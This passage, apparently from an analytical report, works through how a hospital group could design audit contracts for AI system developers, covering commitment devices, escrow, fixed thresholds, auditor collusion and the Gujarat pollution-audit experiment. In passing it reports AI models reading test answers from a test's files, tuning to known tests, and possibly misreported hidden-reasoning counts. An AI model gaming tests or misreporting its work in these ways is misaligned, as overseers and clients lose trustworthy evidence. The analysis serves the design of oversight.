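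Leisten and Vreugdenhil attribute most of the 76% to deterrence. A violation at one plant brings inspectors to all the owner's other plants, so the owner has more to lose. Better information about where to inspect accounts for only about 9 points. A hospital group that buys several products from one developer could copy this by letting a failed audit of one product trigger audits of the others. However, these figures come from a simulation. The two methods also perform more similarly across all firms, at 42% and 48%.

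### What changes when the audit concerns safety

The hospital group's situation differs from all these cases in ways that affect how much it could save.

| | Car insurance | AI answers | Workplace inspections | X-ray system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases available | 500,000 claims | 805 prompts | 16,141 workplace listings | A few deliveries |
| Evidence of past problems | 673 files with established or suspected fraud | A comparison for every answer | Yearly injury counts | Perhaps some planted faults |
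| Price of an audit | 22% of an average claim | 15% of the value of a good answer | About $3,400 | More than three times a fee of 300 |
| Who bears most of the loss | The insurer | The client | Workers | Patients |

With more cases, a client can predict its spending better and learn sooner whether the contract works. An insurer that makes 46,000 investigations can predict its bill closely and soon sees whether they are finding fraud. If the hospital group buys five systems from careful developers and an audit costs 1,000, it should expect to spend 500 on audits, but there is a 59% chance that it will spend nothing and an 8% chance that it will spend 2,000 or more. It needs a reserve for that larger bill, because the threat of an audit is empty if the client can't afford one after a flag. Five deliveries are also too few to show whether the contract works.

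The lack of past cases limits how many indicators the cheap signal can use. A common statistical rule of thumb is to have at least ten examples of the problem for each indicator. Thirteen indicators would require about 130 careless deliveries, more than any client is likely to have. The hospital group should rely on one or two signals obviously connected to the safety work, such as missing test logs, rather than copy the insurer's scoring system.

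The price of an audit matters even more. The insurer investigates when it expects to recover at least what the investigation costs. Under this rule, a client that pays 300 for a system would never buy an audit for 1,000, however suspicious the system looked, because it could recover at most 300. The client can justify the audit only by the carelessness it deters or the harm it prevents. If 20 hospital groups shared the audit, as in the earlier example, each would pay 17% of its fee, which is close to the insurer's ratio.

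The insurer also bears the whole cost of any fraud it misses, so minimizing its own costs leads it to run roughly the right number of audits. A hospital group bears only part of the harm from a missed collapsed lung, so the same approach would lead it to run too few. In the earlier example of faulty deliveries, auditing a flagged system at a price of 1,000 was worthwhile if a fault would do more than $13.5 million of harm. If the group expected to lose only a third of that amount through compensation and lost business, it would not buy the audit until the harm exceeded $40.5 million. To protect patients properly, it has to count their losses in full. Factory and workplace inspectors already work for people outside the firms they inspect, so their experience is a better guide here than the insurer's.

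Dangerous errors are also much rarer than ordinary bad answers. GPT-4o beats the reference about 10 percentage points more often than GPT-4o mini, so even a single comparison gives the client some information. Suppose a careful developer's system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 images and a careless developer's once in 1,000. The chance that a randomly chosen image is free of such errors then differs by only 0.09 percentage points. To create the same incentive by checking single outputs, the client would have to pay over 100 times as much for each good one. The 14% gain on AlpacaEval is therefore weak evidence about the value of a safety audit. Checking the developer's test records, as in the earlier spot check of scanner logs, avoids this problem.

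Clients could collect better evidence by copying OSHA's lottery. A buying group with more flagged systems than it can afford to audit could choose among them at random and later compare the audited systems with the rest. It would be unlikely to detect a difference in patient injuries, since the effect on workplace injuries was hard to detect even with 16,141 listings. It would learn sooner whether audits were making developers more careful by comparing more common outcomes, such as the number of faults repaired or the share of agreed tests completed for the next version.

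## Making the promise to audit believable

Most of the calculations so far assume that the client audits whenever its contract says it will. But if the contract has deterred carelessness, every flag is a false alarm and the client would rather save the audit fee. A developer that foresees this has no reason to be careful.

Suppose the hospital group may penalise a developer only after a failed audit. Each audit costs the group 50, and the developer pays it 300 if the audit fails. A careful developer fails 5% of audits, so auditing one of its flagged deliveries recovers 15 on average, for a net loss of 35. If careful developers make 100 deliveries a year, about ten are flagged. Auditing all of them costs about 500 and recovers about 150 in penalties, all paid by developers that did the work.

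The draft clause says that the client "shall" appoint an auditor after a flag, but only the developer could sue over a skipped audit, and a developer that has just been flagged is unlikely to insist on one. The two sides might even agree to skip it. The audit costs them a combined 50, while the penalty only moves money between them, so both can gain by skipping the audit and splitting the saving.

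### Auditing at a loss

The car insurer's best cutoff was the point where an investigation just covered its cost, but that calculation left out deterrence. Dionne and colleagues prove that deterrence lowers the best cutoff when the warning signs are finely graded. Just below the break-even point, an extra investigation loses the insurer almost no money, but the possibility of being investigated discourages some policyholders from cheating. The insurer should therefore investigate some claims just below that point, even though it expects to lose money on them.

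They infer that an insurer should not run its investigation unit as a profit centre, judged by the money it makes, because the unit would stop investigating claims when doing so loses money. The hospital group could easily make this mistake. If its purchasing department were credited with penalties and charged for audits, it would show a loss of 350 in the year described above, and a new finance director might well tell it to stop auditing.

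Bonuses can have the same effect. A flat bonus for each fraud caught will lead staff to concentrate on the groups where fraud is easiest to find and neglect the rest. Dionne and colleagues suggest a bonus that rises as the success rate falls. If audits catch carelessness four times as often at small developers as at large ones, the bonus for catching it at a large one should be four times as big. In the hospital group, the bonus would go to the staff who choose what to audit, since the outside auditor's fee should not depend on its findings.

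### What happens without commitment

If the client can't commit to an audit policy, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If every developer were careful, the client would stop auditing, developers would then stop being careful, and auditing would become worthwhile again. In the stable outcome, developers are careful only some of the time and the client audits only some of the time, at rates that leave each side indifferent between its two options.

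Carelessness saves the developer 100. If the client audits a share *a* of flagged deliveries, carelessness adds 300 × 0.395 × *a* to the developer's expected penalties. The saving equals the added penalties when *a* is about 84%.

The client is indifferent to auditing when an audit brings in, on average, exactly what it costs, which requires one audit in six to fail. Careful developers fail 5% of audits and careless ones fail 80%, so about 16% of flagged deliveries must be careless. Careless deliveries are flagged five times as often as careful ones, so the client breaks even when about 3.6% of all deliveries are careless.

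In 1,000 deliveries, about 36 are then careless, 114 are flagged, and the client audits 96. If the client could commit to auditing the same 84% of flags, there would be no careless deliveries and it would buy only 84 audits. It would lose 35 on each audit, or about 3 per delivery. If care is worth 1,000 to the hospital group, carelessness costs it about 36 per delivery. The group should therefore be willing to pay up to the difference, about 33 per delivery, to be able to commit.

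The outcome changes a great deal with the price of an audit and the size of the penalty.

| Price of an audit | Penalty | Flagged deliveries audited | Deliveries that are careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 | 84% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 300 | 84% | 11% |
| 200 | 300 | 84% | 48% |
| More than 240 | 300 | 0% | 100% |
| 50 | 600 | 42% | 0.9% |
| 50 | More than 1,000 | 100% | 0% |

As the price of an audit rises, the client keeps auditing 84% of the time until it stops auditing entirely, because that rate depends only on what makes the developer indifferent between care and carelessness. A more expensive audit is worthwhile only if the developer is careless more often. Above a price of 240, an audit would lose money even if the client knew the developer had been careless. An AAL-2 audit costs roughly 1,000, so with a penalty of 300, the client wouldn't carry out its threat to audit unless something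 else made it do so.

If an audit costs 50, a penalty above 1,000 would solve the problem, but careful developers that fail because of auditor errors would then pay for the audits, and the client would profit from those errors. The no-commitment contracts of Saig and colleagues rely on a similar effect.

The threat also becomes more believable, without a higher penalty, if the audit helps protect patients or the cheap test raises fewer false alarms. If catching a careless delivery lets the hospital group prevent harm worth 1,000, on top of the penalty, the share of careless deliveries falls from 3.6% to 0.7%. If instead the test flagged only 1% of careful deliveries rather than 10%, a flag would be much stronger evidence of carelessness, and the share would fall from 3.6% to 0.4%.

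### How the best contract changes

The client can also redesign the payments to give itself a reason to audit. Khalil (1991), in *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, suggests thinking of the client as two people. One writes the contract, and the other later decides whether to audit and cares only about the money still at stake. The first can make the developer work harder only by giving the second more to gain from an audit.

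Khalil applies this idea to hidden effort in a model close to the running example. In this model, shirking always produces a bad result and hard work usually produces a good one. After a bad result, the client may pay for an audit that never errs, and an agent caught shirking gets nothing. Khalil proves that the best contract with audits can't eliminate shirking and that the client must audit at random.

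Paying more after a bad result reduces shirking in this model because it makes the client's threat to audit more believable. The client keeps that payment if an audit catches the agent shirking, so a larger payment gives it more reason to audit. Suppose hard work succeeds 90% of the time and an audit costs 50. The agent shirks 2% of the time if the client pays 300 after a bad result, but only 0.9% of the time if the client pays 600. When good results are valuable enough and audits are cheap, the best contract may even pay more for a bad result than for a good one. A software developer could exploit such a contract by getting itself flagged on purpose, so the hospital group shouldn't use one. The group can instead hold back more of the fee until any audit is finished, which gives it the same reason to audit.

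In *Auditing Without Commitment*, Khalil (1997) also studies a supplier that knows its own costs and may overstate them, and finds that the client is more likely to audit when it can't commit than when it can. A client that can commit orders less from a supplier that reports high costs, which makes lying less profitable and reduces the need for audits. A client that can't commit orders more, because a larger order lets it recover more from a liar, but this also makes lying more tempting. If overstating costs gains the supplier 1 per unit and the penalty is 100, an order of 50 units requires an audit 33% of the time and an order of 80 units 44%. So frequent audits don't show that a client is good at keeping its promises.

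The timing of the check also matters. In Strausz (2005), *Timing of Verification Procedures*, the contract specifies a way to check the agent but does not commit the client to using it. The client can check either during the work or after seeing the result. Waiting is better in this model because a careful agent never fails, so a failure proves shirking and the client is sure to investigate it. This threat deters all shirking, so no failures occur. Jost (2023), *Auditing versus monitoring and the role of commitment*, finds the opposite when results and checks can mislead. Without commitment, checking during the work then gets more effort from the agent, partly because the client has more freedom to set payments that make its checks worthwhile.

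The hospital group's flags are often false alarms, so its position is closer to Jost's model. It could look at some scanner tests while the developer runs them, though this would give up much of the saving from auditing only on suspicion.

A client can also lose its reason to audit if it learns too much about the supplier's costs beforehand. In *Mediated audits*, Pollrich has the supplier report its costs to a mediator, who picks a contract at random with odds that depend on the report. The client sees the contract but not the report, so it remains unsure of the supplier's costs and still has a reason to audit.

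Pollrich's result is about hidden costs, but the same difficulty arises when a flagged developer offers an explanation. Suppose careful developers are twice as likely as careless ones to have a convincing excuse. In the equilibrium above, hearing such an excuse would cut the chance that a flagged developer was careless from 16% to 8%. The audit would then bring in only 34 on average, and the hospital group would skip it. The group should therefore order the audit before considering the explanation, and pass the explanation on to the auditor.

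### Devices that bind the client

A commitment device works by making a skipped audit cost at least as much as it saves. In the running example, a client acting alone must lose at least 35 if it skips the audit. If the client could make a side deal with the developer, the loss must be at least 50, and the money must go to a third party.

| Device | What it costs the client | How the client could still avoid auditing |
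|---|---|---|
| Prepaid retainer with an auditor | Paying for audits it may not need | Arrange a private refund, or use the auditor's time for other work |
| Audit fee held in escrow and forfeited if there is no audit | The escrow agent's fee and money tied up | Report a flagged delivery as clean |
| Third party that runs the cheap test and orders the audit | A fee for every delivery, including clean ones | Supply easy test images, or choose a third party that depends on its business |
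| Insurer that requires audits as a condition of cover | Possibly a higher premium, and the risk of losing cover | Hide the flag and hope that no claim follows |
| Published audit counts | Little money, but years of building a record | Raise the threshold so that there are few flags to audit |

A retainer works because the client has already paid for the audits. The next audit costs nothing extra and may bring in a penalty, so the client has good reason to go ahead. The difficulty is deciding how many audits to buy. With 20 careful deliveries, the hospital group expects two flags, but there is about a 4% chance of more than four. Prepaying for four audits costs 200, twice the expected bill, although the group can use any left over to check clean deliveries at random.

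With escrow, the client deposits the fee before the developer starts work. The escrow agent pays the auditor after a flag, or gives the money to a charity if no audit report arrives by a deadline. If the money went to the developer instead, which would look fairer, the client and developer could agree to skip the audit and share it. If an audit costs 1,000, the client must deposit about 1,000, which a small clinic may be unable to set aside.

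Several clients could share the cost of audits. Picard (1996), in *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud*, proposes that insurers fund a common agency in advance to pay part of their audit costs. Investigating a claim then costs each insurer less, so each is more likely to do it. If such an agency paid half the price of an audit in the running example, the share of careless deliveries would fall from 3.6% to 0.9%. If it paid 35 of the 50 that an audit costs, the client could afford to audit even if every developer were careful. But competitors may not want to cooperate. Boccard and Legros (2002), in *Audit Competition in Insurance Oligopolies*, find that insurers gain from a joint audit agency only when competition between them is moderate.

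Delegating the audit decision can make the promise believable even within one organisation. In *Delegation as Commitment*, Melumad and Mookherjee (1989) consider a government that can make binding promises about the totals of its tax audits but not about individual cases. The government can do as well as under full commitment by giving a manager authority over the audits and basing the manager's pay only on the totals. The hospital group could similarly give a safety office its own audit budget and not reward the office for underspending. The group's executives could still take money from that budget or replace the office's manager, so this is a weaker commitment than giving the decision to an outsider.

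An outsider must be independent of both the developer and the client. *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) shows that when the client can't commit and the developer can easily corrupt the auditor, the auditor may be useless even if the penalties for fraud are very heavy.

If an insurer makes the audit a condition of insurance, the client has a reason to audit because it could otherwise lose its cover. Suppose a flagged system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a claim of 50,000. By skipping an audit that costs 35, the client would put 50 of expected cover at risk. That is enough to make the client audit if the insurer would really refuse the claim, but an insurer that wants to keep a large hospital group as a customer may overlook the breach.

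### Reputation and published counts

Tax agencies and other regulators have a simpler way to commit to auditing, because they audit year after year. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) argue in *Audits as Signals* that people can predict what such an agency will do from what it does now, so the commitment problem disappears. That seems too optimistic for a hospital group that buys five systems and has had perhaps one of them flagged.

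Dionne and colleagues model how such a reputation forms. Policyholders start with a guess about the audit rate and revise it after hearing what happened to other people's claims. Suppose a developer initially considers every audit rate equally likely. The hospital group needs the developer to expect audits of at least 84% of flagged deliveries, which takes five reported flags, all of them audited. If the group skipped one audit, it would need eleven reported flags in total. Since careful developers are flagged once in ten deliveries, five flags would take about 50 deliveries. A buying group could build that record in a reasonable time, but few single clients could.

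Published counts are also weak evidence of audit quality. In an example from Kotowski and colleagues, a competent tax agency audits half of all low reports, and everybody reports honestly. An agency that could never detect a lie could copy this policy and collect just as much, because nobody would notice its weakness when there were no lies to find. To prove its competence, the good agency has to do something the weak one would not find worth copying, such as auditing 60% of low reports when 50% would be enough for deterrence. A record with no failed audits may therefore mean that deterrence works or that the auditor can't detect lies. A client that publishes its counts should also publish who did the audits and what they examined.

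### Letting the developer see the commitment

A retainer that the developer doesn't know about has little effect. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies clients whose temptation to break a promise varies and is known only to them. Under a standard restriction on what the other side may infer from an unexpected offer, every client does only as well as if it were known to be the least trustworthy.

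Li's clients break promises to pay rather than promises to audit, but the running example gives a similar result. Suppose half of a developer's clients have secretly prepaid for every audit. The other half need to audit only 69% of their flags to keep the average at 84%, and the developer is still careless in 3.6% of deliveries to both groups. Secret prepayment would reduce carelessness only if more than 84% of clients had prepaid.

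Li also finds that disclosing information about commitment helps only if it rules out the worst case. If a certificate shows that a client has prepaid for between two and six audits, a developer should assume only two. The hospital group should therefore have its auditor or escrow agent confirm to the developer exactly how much money the group has deposited and that the group can't withdraw it.

Even a visible deposit doesn't stop the client from changing the threshold for a flag. Suppose the hospital group quietly raises its limit from 12 errors to 20, which flags only 1% of careful deliveries and 10% of careless ones. Its average audit cost per careful delivery falls from 5 to 0.5, and it can still truthfully report that it audits every flag. But carelessness now adds only 24 to the developer's expected penalties and still saves it 100, so a developer that suspects the change will skip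 the work.

The client should therefore fix the threshold before the developer starts. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) makes a related point about a screener that chooses the precision of its test in private. Because the other side has to guess the precision, the screener ends up with a worse one than it would have announced. It can avoid this by publicly committing to the precision, or to a standard for approval, before the other side puts in its effort.

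For the hospital group, this means giving a third party the threshold and a sealed copy of the 300 images before work begins. An illustrative addition to the draft clause could combine this with the escrow:

> Before the developer begins work, the client shall deposit the audit fee, the 300 reference images and the error threshold with the escrow agent, who shall confirm the deposit to the developer without revealing the images. On delivery, the escrow agent shall run the test and, if the test flags the work, instruct the auditor. If the auditor has not reported within sixty working days, the escrow agent shall pay the fee to the charity named in Schedule D.

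The client could still save money by hiring a less thorough auditor. Schedule A should therefore specify the work the auditor must do as well as the auditor's name.

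## Keeping the signal and the auditor honest

Escrow and a fixed threshold can stop the client from quietly skipping audits. But the developer can also defeat the contract, either by making careless work look clean on the cheap test or by influencing the auditor.

### When careless developers can hide the flag

The car insurer's warning signs, such as falsified bills, are useful only if fraudsters can't easily suppress them. Dionne and colleagues extend their model to include fraudsters who sometimes can suppress them. Each has some chance, s, of suppressing a sign that would otherwise have appeared, and the insurer can't see who has this ability.

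Suppose a sign would appear in a share f of fraudulent claims if nobody interfered, and in a share h of honest ones. If all fraudsters are equally good at hiding it, the sign is still evidence of fraud as long as

(1 − s) × f > h.

The signal therefore becomes useless when s reaches 1 − h/f, which is 1 minus the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio. The hospital group's flag has a ratio of 5, so it remains informative until careless developers can hide 80% of their flags. A flag with a ratio of 1.5 becomes useless when they can hide 33%.

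Dionne and colleagues prove that the insurer should still rank claims by likelihood ratio and investigate those above a cutoff. It should calculate the ratios for an average fraudster, giving more weight to the kinds of fraudster on whom extra audits would save the most money. The rule works less well than before because the insurer has to investigate more honest claims to catch the same share of frauds.

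The following table applies the idea to the running example.

| Flags that careless developers can hide | Careless deliveries still flagged | Penalty needed if the client audits only flagged deliveries | Careful deliveries audited if the penalty is 253 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 253 | 10% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 339 | 30% |
| 50% | 25% | 513 | 42% |
| 80% | 10% | 1,333 | 53% |

In the last row, the client audits as many deliveries as it would with no test at all.

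These figures assume that a developer doesn't know whether it will manage to hide a flag. If half of developers know that they can always hide one, a penalty of 513 has no effect on them, because the client never audits a clean delivery. To deter everyone with a penalty of 253, the client would have to audit 53% of all deliveries, flagged or not. The insurer is in a better position because it doesn't need to deter every fraudster. It also saves money on the frauds it catches, and a fraudster who hides one sign may still show another.

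Manipulation will probably get worse over time. Dionne and colleagues suggest that future work model how fraudsters learn to conceal evidence and how insurers change their warning signs in response. They note that people with few scruples about fraud gain most from learning to hide it. Similarly, the developers most inclined to skip safety work have the most reason to study the hospital group's test.

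### Tuning to a known test

The model of Saig and colleagues covers gaming only if the client has listed it among the developer's options. As an example of an unlisted option, they describe a provider adjusting the length of its answers because the contract pays for length.

The paper's own AlpacaEval contract has this weakness because it pays the provider more for short answers. The provider earns $0.03 for a long answer and, with GPT-4o, about $0.22 on average for a short one, which the client also pays a person to compare with a reference answer. A provider that noticed this would make every answer short. If the short answers stayed equally good, the client would receive $0.92 of value per answer, pay $0.22 to the provider and $0.30 for the comparison, and keep $0.40. It would keep $1.00 under the contract as planned and $0.88 with no audits.

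Saig and colleagues consider unit tests and human ratings much harder to game, since a program usually has to work to pass its tests. This is less reassuring for safety work, which may barely affect a test score. Even coding tests can leak their answers, and the models in Kouremetis's experiment read them from the test's files.

Tuning to known tests is a familiar problem in AI. Public test questions have often ended up in training data, sometimes by accident, and developers have entered specially tuned versions of their models in public rankings. Both make a good score weaker evidence that a developer did its safety work, though neither proves that the developer skipped it.

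### Secret and rotating tests

A secret test makes tuning more expensive. In the earlier example, tuning to the old images cost 20 and saved the developer 80, so a client that audited only flagged deliveries needed a penalty of 1,067. If secrecy raised that cost to 81, the original penalty of 253 would be enough.

The hospital group should run the test on its own computers to keep the images secret. If the system runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives every image and could keep copies. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to view, retain or train on auditors' test material without consent. They also suggest planting canary data, meaning distinctive items that can later reveal whether a model has trained on the test.

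Keeping the test images secret makes it harder for a developer to challenge an unfair flag. The client can let the developer inspect the images after each test and then retire them, but this uses up images quickly. A hospital group with 3,000 suitable images could run only ten tests of 300. If a radiologist needs two minutes to label an image, labeling each replacement set takes ten hours.

A new set may also be harder than the old one. Suppose a careful developer's system averages 8.6 errors on the old set and its errors vary only by chance. The threshold of 12 flags about 10% of careful deliveries. If the new images caused a fifth more errors on average, it would flag about 24%. The client should test a version of the system it already knows on each new set and adjust the threshold before the developer starts work.

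### Signals the developer doesn't control

Some signals are hard to manipulate because they come from someone else. The hospital group could count how often its radiologists correct the system's rankings, or ask other hospitals about faults. These signals take staff time to collect and arrive only after patients have been exposed to the system.

A developer's own reports are easier to manipulate. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* discusses AI services that charge for hidden processing, where the customer has to trust the provider's count. In its tests, estimates of one model's amount of hidden reasoning were right less than half the time, even though some trials accepted any estimate within 25% of the true figure. The paper proposes secure logs that an auditor can verify without seeing the provider's trade secrets. The hospital group could similarly have the developer send scanner-test logs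 to an outside record-keeper as each test finishes. The developer couldn't rewrite the logs after a flag, though it could still enter false results at the time of the test.

### Random audits and retesting

Random audits of clean deliveries deter tuning even when the client can't prevent it. With a penalty of 500, the client in the earlier example had to audit 13% of clean deliveries as well as every flagged one. At 1,000 per audit, the random audits add about 117 to the average cost of a careful delivery.

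These audits also help the client detect manipulation. If developers are careful, about 5% of audited clean deliveries should fail. In 40 such audits, the client would expect two failures and would see six or more only about 1% of the time. A buying group could collect results from 40 audits, but the hospital group on its own probably couldn't.

The client also needs to retest after updates. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* points out that a provider can replace models, prompts or tools without changing what the customer sees. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse when a material change undermines them, but they warn auditors against overreacting to small changes, which is sensible because false alarms are costly. The audit report would name the version, settings and use it covers, and define which changes require another review.

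Suppose the developer updates the X-ray system every month, and the client runs the cheap test each time. A careful developer has a 72% chance of at least one flag during the year. Auditing after every flag would cost the client an average of 1,200 a year.

The client could instead repeat the test on fresh images after a flag and audit only if the test flags the system again. If errors on the two sets are independent, the average cost falls to 120. A carelessly made update is less likely to be audited this way, so the penalty needed to deter carelessness in any one update roughly doubles. But a developer that stayed careless all year would still have a 97% chance of being flagged twice in at least one month.

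### Why a larger penalty can corrupt the auditor

A developer that can't avoid an audit may try to influence its result. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, consider shareholders who rely on auditors because they know less than their manager. An internal auditor is free but may collude with the manager, while an external auditor costs money but never colludes. The best contract may include random external audits.

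The two economists also find that the largest possible penalty is undesirable, because a manager with more to lose can offer a larger bribe. This is another limit on raising penalties and auditing less often.

Suzuki (2011), in *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing*, finds that to prevent a bribe, the client must pay the auditor at least as much for revealing damaging information as the bribe would be worth to the auditor. A bribe may be worth less to the auditor than it costs the developer, because secret payments are hard to arrange.

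In the running example, a developer that is about to fail an audit would pay up to 253 for a pass. If the auditor got only 60% of the bribe's value, perhaps because the developer had to disguise it as a consulting contract, the bribe would be worth about 152 to the auditor. The client would have to pay the auditor at least that much for each failure it reported. If the client raised the penalty to 2,532 and audited a tenth as often, that payment would have to be about 1,519.

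Rewarding auditors when they fail a developer is a bad idea here. Suzuki assumes that auditors can't fabricate evidence, but an AI auditor uses judgement and might fail careful developers to collect the reward. The Illinois and California laws described earlier also prohibit basing an auditor's pay on its findings.

The client can instead make collusion risky. Khalil and Lawarree derive the cost of collusion from the risk of later detection. Suppose a second auditor rechecks 20% of audits and would expose a false pass 80% of the time. The first auditor then has a 16% chance of being caught, so it will refuse a bribe worth 152 only if it stands to lose at least 950 in fees, penalties and future business. With the higher developer penalty, that minimum rises to about 9,500. Honest auditors will sometimes disagree, so the client should act on a pattern of errors rather than one disputed result.

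### The Gujarat experiment

An audit market can fail without bribery. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

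The researchers had independent engineering colleges repeat some measurements. For particulates, a common form of air pollution, auditors had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Auditors had reported 73% of readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Factories reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, although a proper one cost around $800 for a typical textile plant, so many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

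The experiment covered 473 factories and changed the rules for about half of them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a few weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned $700.

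Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution at the factories under the new rules, so better firms joining the scheme can't fully explain the improvement.

The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly by discharging cleaner waste water. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

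This is the best available evidence that independent auditors can change the behaviour of the firms they audit, but it doesn't show which of the new rules mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments had an effect of their own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules support one another. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with rechecks. Without rechecks, auditors could take a higher fee and do no more work.

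Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, but didn't introduce them until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations.

### Who should choose and pay the AI auditor

In the hospital group's draft clause, the client appoints and pays the auditor. This avoids the conflict of interest in Gujarat but creates another. The client collects the penalty after a failure, so an auditor that wants more work from the client may be too harsh. If the client has already announced a launch date, the auditor may instead feel pressure to pass the system.

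| Who chooses and pays | Main risk |
|---|---|
| The developer | The auditor is lenient to win more work and keep its access |
| The client | The auditor favours whichever result suits the client |
| A buying group, by random draw | There may be too few qualified auditors to draw from |
| An insurer | The auditor may neglect harm that the policy doesn't cover |
| A regulator or industry fund | Clients may wait a long time, and an industry fund may favour developers |

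Brundage and colleagues warn that a fee independent of the result isn't enough, since an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favourable report. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but don't recommend a payment model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

The hospital group could come closest to the Gujarat rules by having a buying group draw an auditor at random from a list the developer has accepted in advance. The fee should be fixed and high enough to pay for the work. Both sides should disclose any business with the listed auditors, and auditors shouldn't sell consulting services to developers they audit. In other industries, auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence.

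A true random draw may be difficult in AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. An auditor of the X-ray system also needs to understand medical imaging, so the list might contain only two or three names. Rechecks matter more when the list is this short, because the developer can get to know every auditor on it.

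Rechecks also work better for a buying group than for a single buyer. If the hospital group buys five systems a year from careful developers, it will audit one every two years on average. Rechecking 20% of those audits would mean one recheck a decade, which is too few to deter an auditor from cutting corners. A buying group with 200 deliveries a year would order about 20 audits and four rechecks. If each recheck covered a sample of the records and cost 200, rechecks would add only 4 to the average cost of a delivery.

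### Warning signs

A client can look for signs of manipulation in its ordinary records. The table includes a way to investigate each sign, because each may have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many deliveries make 10 to 12 errors when 13 would trigger an audit | Developers fix faults until they meet the limit | Run a second test on fresh images |
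| The system makes 5 errors on used images and 20 on fresh ones | The fresh images are harder | Run both sets on an older version |
| Flags become rarer, but incidents and radiologists' corrections don't | Staff use the system more or report more faults | Compare rates per image and audit some clean deliveries |
| An auditor charges less than the work should cost | It has found a faster method | Ask for its working papers and staff hours |
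| An auditor passes 60 deliveries in a row | Its audits raise fewer false alarms than expected | Have it examine a copy with planted faults |
| Rechecks find more problems than the original audits | The second auditor is stricter | Have a third auditor examine a few disputed cases |
| Updates arrive just before scheduled tests | The developer has a regular release date | Test without notice at another time |

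The run of 60 passes is suspicious because the running example's audit wrongly fails 5% of careful deliveries. Even if every developer were careful, an honest auditor would have less than a 5% chance of passing 60 deliveries in a row.

Gujarat shows why the client needs to investigate before acting. Readings just below the limit could have meant factories were doing exactly enough to comply. Only the repeat measurements revealed that auditors were inventing results. The hospital group's contract should therefore let a warning sign trigger a fresh test or a recheck, but not a cut in the developer's pay.
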